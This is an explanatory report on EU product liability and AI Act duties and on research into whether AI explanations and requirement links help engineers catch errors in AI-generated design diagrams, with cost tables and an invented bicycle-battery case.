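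Under Article 9, if the claimant presents a plausible case, the court must require the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require evidence in an easily understandable form, so a folder of raw prompts may not be enough.

Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose such evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. A battery that catches fire during normal charging might well meet the last condition.

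A further presumption applies if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complexity, along with cases in which the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. To benefit from the presumption, the claimant doesn't have to explain the system's characteristics or how they made proof harder. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

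Recital 48 matters more for the app than for the diagram. People can show that a battery charges at 46 °C without understanding a language model, but if a rider was hurt after the app labelled a hot battery safe, the model's behaviour would be in dispute.

A manufacturer without records doesn't automatically lose, because Article 9 covers only evidence at its disposal and the directive doesn't require firms to store their prompts. But the manufacturer may have no evidence to rebut a presumption. A dated test in which that battery design stopped charging at 45 °C would give it a real defence. The generation record would help less, since it shows how the diagram was made rather than how the battery behaves. It could even help the rider by showing that nobody reviewed the draft. Recital 46 adds that courts should presume a defect if a product can't log its own operation as the law requires,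 but this concerns logs from use, not the history of the design.

The firm can't escape liability by saying it didn't understand the model. Article 11 offers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but a test in a heated chamber could have revealed this one. The assistant is not part of the bicycle, so its maker is not liable as the manufacturer of a component, and the firm would have to rely on its contract to recover any money. If another company's model runs inside the app, an injured rider may be able to claim from both companies.

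The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the normal limit on liability as 10 years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The firm should keep its test results at least that long, because the provider will probably have withdrawn the model by then.

### Logging and explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act requires logs and explanations for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must automatically record events while they operate. The provider and the firm using the system must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the firm using it to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation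 of certain decisions that seriously affect them, such as the rejection of a job application. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, so it need not describe how a neural network works.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as hiring and education. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, notes that the obligations themselves remain unchanged.

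The diagram assistant is probably not high-risk, even when it helps to design a safety-critical battery, because it isn't a component of the bicycle and drawing diagrams is not one of the listed uses. A neural network inside the battery that decides when to stop charging would be a safety component. But EU law generally treats pedal-assisted bicycles as machinery, and since the amendment the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for such AI under the Machinery Regulation, so the bicycle firm would have to check that regulation for its duties.

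## What explanations do for engineers, and what they cost

A test can show that a battery stops charging at 45 °C, but an engineer usually reviews the diagram long before there is a battery to test. An explanation or a source link is worth providing if it makes this review faster or helps the engineer catch more mistakes. Engineers who use diagram tools expect both benefits, but in experiments, explanations have mostly led people to accept more right answers without helping them reject wrong ones.

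### Ten engineers in regulated industries

Shah and colleagues interviewed ten requirements engineers for 90 to 120 minutes each. The engineers worked in fields such as aerospace, cars, medical devices and energy, and had 2 to more than 20 years of experience. Seven still used AI tools for design diagrams, and three had stopped. Most used products that turn a written description into a diagram, such as DiagramGPT, MyMap.ai and Eraser.io.

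The tools produced first drafts in minutes, where some teams had needed days or weeks. But nine of the ten engineers said they couldn't see why the output looked as it did. Diagrams lacked components, simplified the system's behaviour or left out error handling. In one car project, a diagram omitted interactions between the braking system and the central controller, and the tool gave no warning.

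The engineers therefore checked everything by hand. An engineer in telecoms had planned two weeks for a design phase that took nearly six, and blamed the checking. Another, in industrial automation, said the team spent more time double-checking than it would have spent drawing the diagrams itself. Some firms added a formal phase to their project plans for validating tool output. A team at an energy company kept the diagrams internal because it couldn't explain them.

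Teams compared the generated diagrams with ones they had drawn themselves, held review meetings with safety experts, and used traceability matrices to look for missing requirements. One engineer tried rewording the requirements, but the results were inconsistent.

Participants most wanted an automatic link from each part of a diagram to the requirement behind it. The aerospace engineer thought this could save days or even weeks of work. Participants also asked for reasons in their own industry's terms and for automatic checks against safety standards.

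### How far the interviews go

Interviews with ten volunteers recruited through LinkedIn can show that these problems occur in real projects and what they look like, but not how common they are. Even in a random sample, a result of nine out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. People who agree to a long interview about AI tools may also have stronger opinions than those who ignore the invitation. The researchers asked specifically about problems caused by unexplained output, which may have encouraged participants to blame their problems on it.

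The work that took six weeks had been planned for two. Nobody knows how long the same team would have taken by hand. Shah and colleagues report that participants attributed such delays to the lack of explanations, though many of the complaints were about diagrams that were wrong. An explanation might have helped the car engineers notice the missing braking interactions sooner, but somebody would still have had to draw them. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes than the tools used then.

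None of the ten had tried the automatic links in their own work, so the saving of days or weeks is a guess. People may also welcome a feature that doesn't change their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked the explanations, and four said explanations made them more willing to act on the AI's advice. Yet they accepted about as much advice with explanations as without them. Eye tracking suggested that they looked at the explanation instead of the shift plan they were deciding on. Meske and colleagues drew on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts for their proposals, but did not test whether the resulting explanations improved decisions.

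### Experiments with right and wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, along with answers from an AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance so that half were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

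| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was so high because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources had the effect an engineer would want, raising agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources eliminated almost all of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

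Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Opening a source also roughly doubled the time they spent on a question. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may come from more careful people clicking more often.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to professional judgement. In it, 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars each judged whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1's advice was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

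Some participants also saw separate verdicts from the AI, one based on the photos and one on the car's specifications. This raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but it lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The extra verdicts changed decisions only when they agreed with each other, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement was no evidence of accuracy. A diagram tool that shows green ticks from two models could mislead an engineer in the same way if both models make the same mistakes.

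With both explanations and separate verdicts, participants made the right decision 66.9% of the time, up from 61.8% with neither. They would have reached 75% by always following the AI. This shows how accuracy can rise without anyone getting better at spotting mistakes. If the AI is right with probability a, and people agree with it d percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy changes by

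a·d − (1 − a)·d = (2a − 1)·d

When *a* is 0.75 and *d* is 4, accuracy rises by 2 points, which may be good enough for used cars. In a safety review, however, accepting a diagram with no temperature cut-off is much worse than sending back a correct one, and plain accuracy weights the two mistakes equally.

Few experiments have involved people who do this kind of work. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, recruited 34 people with programming experience, about half of them working as developers. Each reviewed nine changes to Python code with GPT-4o's advice on whether to accept them. Trust in the AI averaged 3.41 on a scale of 1 to 5 when participants saw only its recommendation, 3.77 when they also saw its reasons, and 3.99 when they could read detailed explanations attached to particular lines of code. Agreement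 was highest, at 89%, when participants saw reasons but no detailed explanations.

Gao and colleagues suggest that fuller explanations may lead developers to question the advice more, but their experiment wasn't designed to test whether participants caught bad recommendations, and a fault in the shuffling spread the tasks unevenly across the three versions. The detailed explanations averaged 473 words per code change, which takes about two minutes to read, yet they didn't significantly lengthen the reviews. Many participants probably skipped much of the text, which they could see only by hovering over the code.

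Telling reviewers that a machine wrote something may not make them more careful either. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 385 developers judged code revisions labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complex. In a smaller study cited in the paper, 28 students checked and repaired code differently, and in some respects better, when they knew a language model had written it.

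### Why explanations make wrong answers convincing

An explanation is evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations. Suppose 75% of an assistant's diagrams are right, and the assistant writes a convincing explanation for 90% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones. After reading a convincing explanation, the engineer should put the chance that the diagram is right at

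(0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.85) = 0.76

The explanation has raised the chance that the diagram is right by one percentage point. By comparison, if 95% of right diagrams but only 20% of wrong ones pass a check, a pass would raise that chance to 93%.

Language models are good at arguing for wrong answers. To prepare their experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct, and 9 of the 12 explanations contained no contradiction. Readers often don't work through such arguments. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people judge an explanation by its fluency or signs of expertise, or trust a system more simply because it explains itself. If the explanation also draws attention away from the design, as it seems to have done with the shift plans, the reader may check less than they would with no explanation.

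The other three wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Software that highlights contradictions might therefore help, especially in a long specification, where they are easy to miss.

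Reviewers can also form their own view first. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to engage with a task before seeing the AI's answer, though this took more effort. For the battery, the engineer could read the 40 requirements before opening the diagram and list the ones that need a guard, which would include requirement 17 whatever the assistant wrote about it.

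Two other ideas still need good evidence. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the AI's separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that supporting explanations help more when a user's trust is low. An engineer who already trusts the assistant would then see fewer arguments in its favour.

### Automatic links still need checking

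The links that the Calgary participants wanted resemble the sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because both send the reader to something the model didn't write. An engineer who clicks on the Charging state and sees requirement 16 can check one against the other, as long as the software has linked them correctly.

*Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes language-model agents that generate a system model and record links to the requirements as they go. In the parts that describe the system's structure, at least 98% of requirements had a link. In the parts that describe its behaviour, 67% did with two of the three language models tested, because the software linked the requirements for transitions but not those for states, variables and constants. The battery's 45 °C limit might well be among the unlinked requirements. With the third model, Sonnet, 27% of the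 behaviour links pointed to something that wasn't in the system model.

A false link in a traceability matrix is more dangerous than a missing one because it can make a row look complete, when a gap would have shown the engineer where to look. In early tests for *TraceLLM* (2026), a language model linked most of the items it was given, including many with no real connection. More specific prompts improved the results but didn't remove all the errors, so a firm that uses automatic links has to set aside time to check them.

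### Computing, storage and attribution

Explanations cost little to generate. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the review comments and detailed explanations averaged about 800 words, or roughly 1,060 tokens, per code change. Generating that much text would cost about one cent at an assumed $10 per million tokens and take 11 seconds at 100 tokens per second. Any reasoning beforehand would add to the delay.

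Repeated runs are cheap too, and getting cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost $0.30 per question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. Comparing 20 runs with an old battery specification to 20 without it would have cost $12 at the first price and under 2 cents at the second. Drawing a diagram may take more tokens than answering a multiple-choice question, but even at 100 times the later price, the 40 runs would cost $1.60.

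*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year on average. The fall slows from 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter two years later. The report covers five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, so prices for design work may have fallen at a different rate. Estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of about 3-fold on one maths benchmark and up to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. These figures hold performance constant, so a firm that always switches to the newest model may see no fall in its bills.

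Storing generation records costs almost nothing. If a firm makes 10,000 records a year at 100 kilobytes each, they take up one gigabyte, which costs about 24 cents a year to store at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Activations are much larger. One 2,000-token prompt to Qwen3-8B produces about 590 megabytes of them at two bytes per number. Storing them for 10,000 prompts would cost about $118 a month, so a firm should save activations only for the outputs it wants to investigate.

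The cost of training-data attribution depends on how much data the firm searches. Computing gradients takes about six operations per weight per training token. For a model with 7 billion weights and a billion tokens, a graphics processor that does 400 trillion operations a second would need 29 hours, which would cost about $90 at $3 an hour. Searching 5 trillion tokens would cost about $440,000. These costs depend on the price of raw computing, which Roodman and Bye find is falling much more slowly than the price of a given level of AI performance.

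If the bicycle app adds a 300-token explanation to each of 50,000 answers a month, the firm pays $150 a month and riders wait about three seconds longer for each answer. Riders are probably more like Kim and colleagues' participants than like safety engineers, so many would never open a source. The firm could instead show the relevant sentence of the datasheet next to the answer and test whether riders then reject more wrong answers.

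### Documentation and review time

People's time costs far more. Suppose an engineer costs the firm $80 an hour. Filling in the traceability matrix for the battery's 40 requirements, at three minutes each, takes two hours and costs $160. The 40 test runs cost a few dollars at most, but if an engineer spends an hour setting them up and comparing the diagrams, that hour costs $80.

| Item | Approximate cost | Does it fall with AI prices? |
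|---|---|---|
| Written explanation, 1,060 tokens | 1 cent | Yes |
| 40 runs at 100 times the price of a science question | $1.60 | Yes |
| 10,000 generation records | 24 cents a year | No, but already negligible |
| Gradients for a billion training tokens | $90 | Only with the price of computing |
| Traceability matrix for 40 requirements | $160 | No |
| 30 hours of review | $2,400 | No |

A language model can draft the matrix and other documents, but someone has to check those too. One Calgary participant named engineering time as the biggest cost of using the tools.

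Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they require more evidence before accepting AI-written code than human-written code. If some uncertainty remained, 44% would block AI-written code, compared with 19% for human-written code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI revisions than human ones without further explanation, even when the revisions had passed automated tests. For changes meant to tidy code without altering its behaviour, 146 reviewers rated the AI revision lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. The wording and order of the questions may have exaggerated the gap.

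*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed more than a hundred developers, and only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it. About half of those with eight or more years' experience did so, compared with roughly one in ten of the others. Of all respondents, 99.1% had at least once accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Developers who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported more subtle bugs, although a survey can't establish that one caused the other. A firm can save review time by having engineers skim the output, but it will probably miss more errors.

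### One task done four ways

In an invented case, the bicycle firm has a larger design task that takes an engineer 80 hours by hand. A leading language model can produce a draft in 2 hours, but the engineer needs 90 hours to review it if it has no links to the requirements. If the firm spends 5 hours creating and checking links, the review takes 30 hours. A weaker model that engineers can inspect needs the same linking and review, plus 15 hours to fix mistakes the leading model would not have made.

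| Method | Drafting | Tracing | Review | Rework | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Untraced draft | 2 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 92 |
| Traced draft | 2 | 5 | 30 | 0 | 37 |
| Traced draft from an inspectable model | 2 | 5 | 30 | 15 | 52 |

Working from the untraced draft is slower than working by hand, much as the industrial automation engineer described. Tracing saves 55 hours compared with the untraced draft. The inspectable model is also faster than working by hand, but it would have to cut the remaining review from 30 hours to less than 15 to be faster than the better model. Lower token prices hardly matter, since even a free and instant model would save only the 2 hours of drafting.

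The result depends heavily on the review times:

| Review without links | Review with links | By hand | Untraced | Traced | Inspectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 80 | 92 | 37 | 52 |
| 90 | 80 | 80 | 92 | 87 | 102 |
| 30 | 10 | 80 | 32 | 17 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 80 | 8 | 9 | 24 |

If the links are so unreliable that the review still takes 80 hours, working by hand is fastest. Tracing saves time over an untraced draft only if it shortens the review by more than 5 hours, which it won't do if the draft is already easy to review. The firm can measure the time saved in review by timing a few reviews with and without links, which the Calgary interviews could not do.

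### The cost of missed errors

These totals leave out mistakes that nobody notices during the review. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested how well models write simulations of mechanical systems. Across the eight best models with downloadable weights, 9.9% of tasks produced no working simulation, and another 17.1% produced one that ran but contained physical errors that were hard to detect. Checking only whether the simulation ran would therefore have missed more than half of the failures. One of the Calgary participants said that a mistake caught during requirements analysis might take up a few days, while one that reached implementation or testing could take up weeks.

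Suppose that working by hand leaves an average of 0.5 errors in the finished design, and so does the untraced draft with its 90 hours of review. The traced draft leaves 1.0, because reviewers trust the links too much. The inspectable model leaves 0.7, because engineers can investigate suspicious parts. If each missed error later costs C hours, the expected total is the working time plus the number of missed errors times C:

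| Cost of a missed error | By hand | Untraced | Traced | Inspectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 85 | 97 | 47 | 59 |
| 60 hours | 110 | 122 | 97 | 94 |
| 200 hours | 180 | 192 | 237 | 192 |

The traced draft is best when a missed error loses the firm less than 50 hours. Between 50 and 140 hours the inspectable model is best, and above 140 hours the firm should do the work by hand. The inspectable model's advantage depends on the assumption that engineers miss fewer of its errors. But a weaker model makes more errors, so they might miss more.

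The traced draft saves 43 hours over working by hand, and the firm could spend some of them on a second check. An engineer who hasn't seen the links or explanations could spend 10 hours looking for each requirement in the design, which would bring the work to 47 hours. If the check halves the expected number of missed errors to 0.5, the expected total is 77 hours when a missed error adds 60 hours and 147 when it adds 200, the lowest of any method in both cases. When a missed error adds only 10 hours, the check isn't worthwhile, because it raises the expected total from 47 hours to 52.
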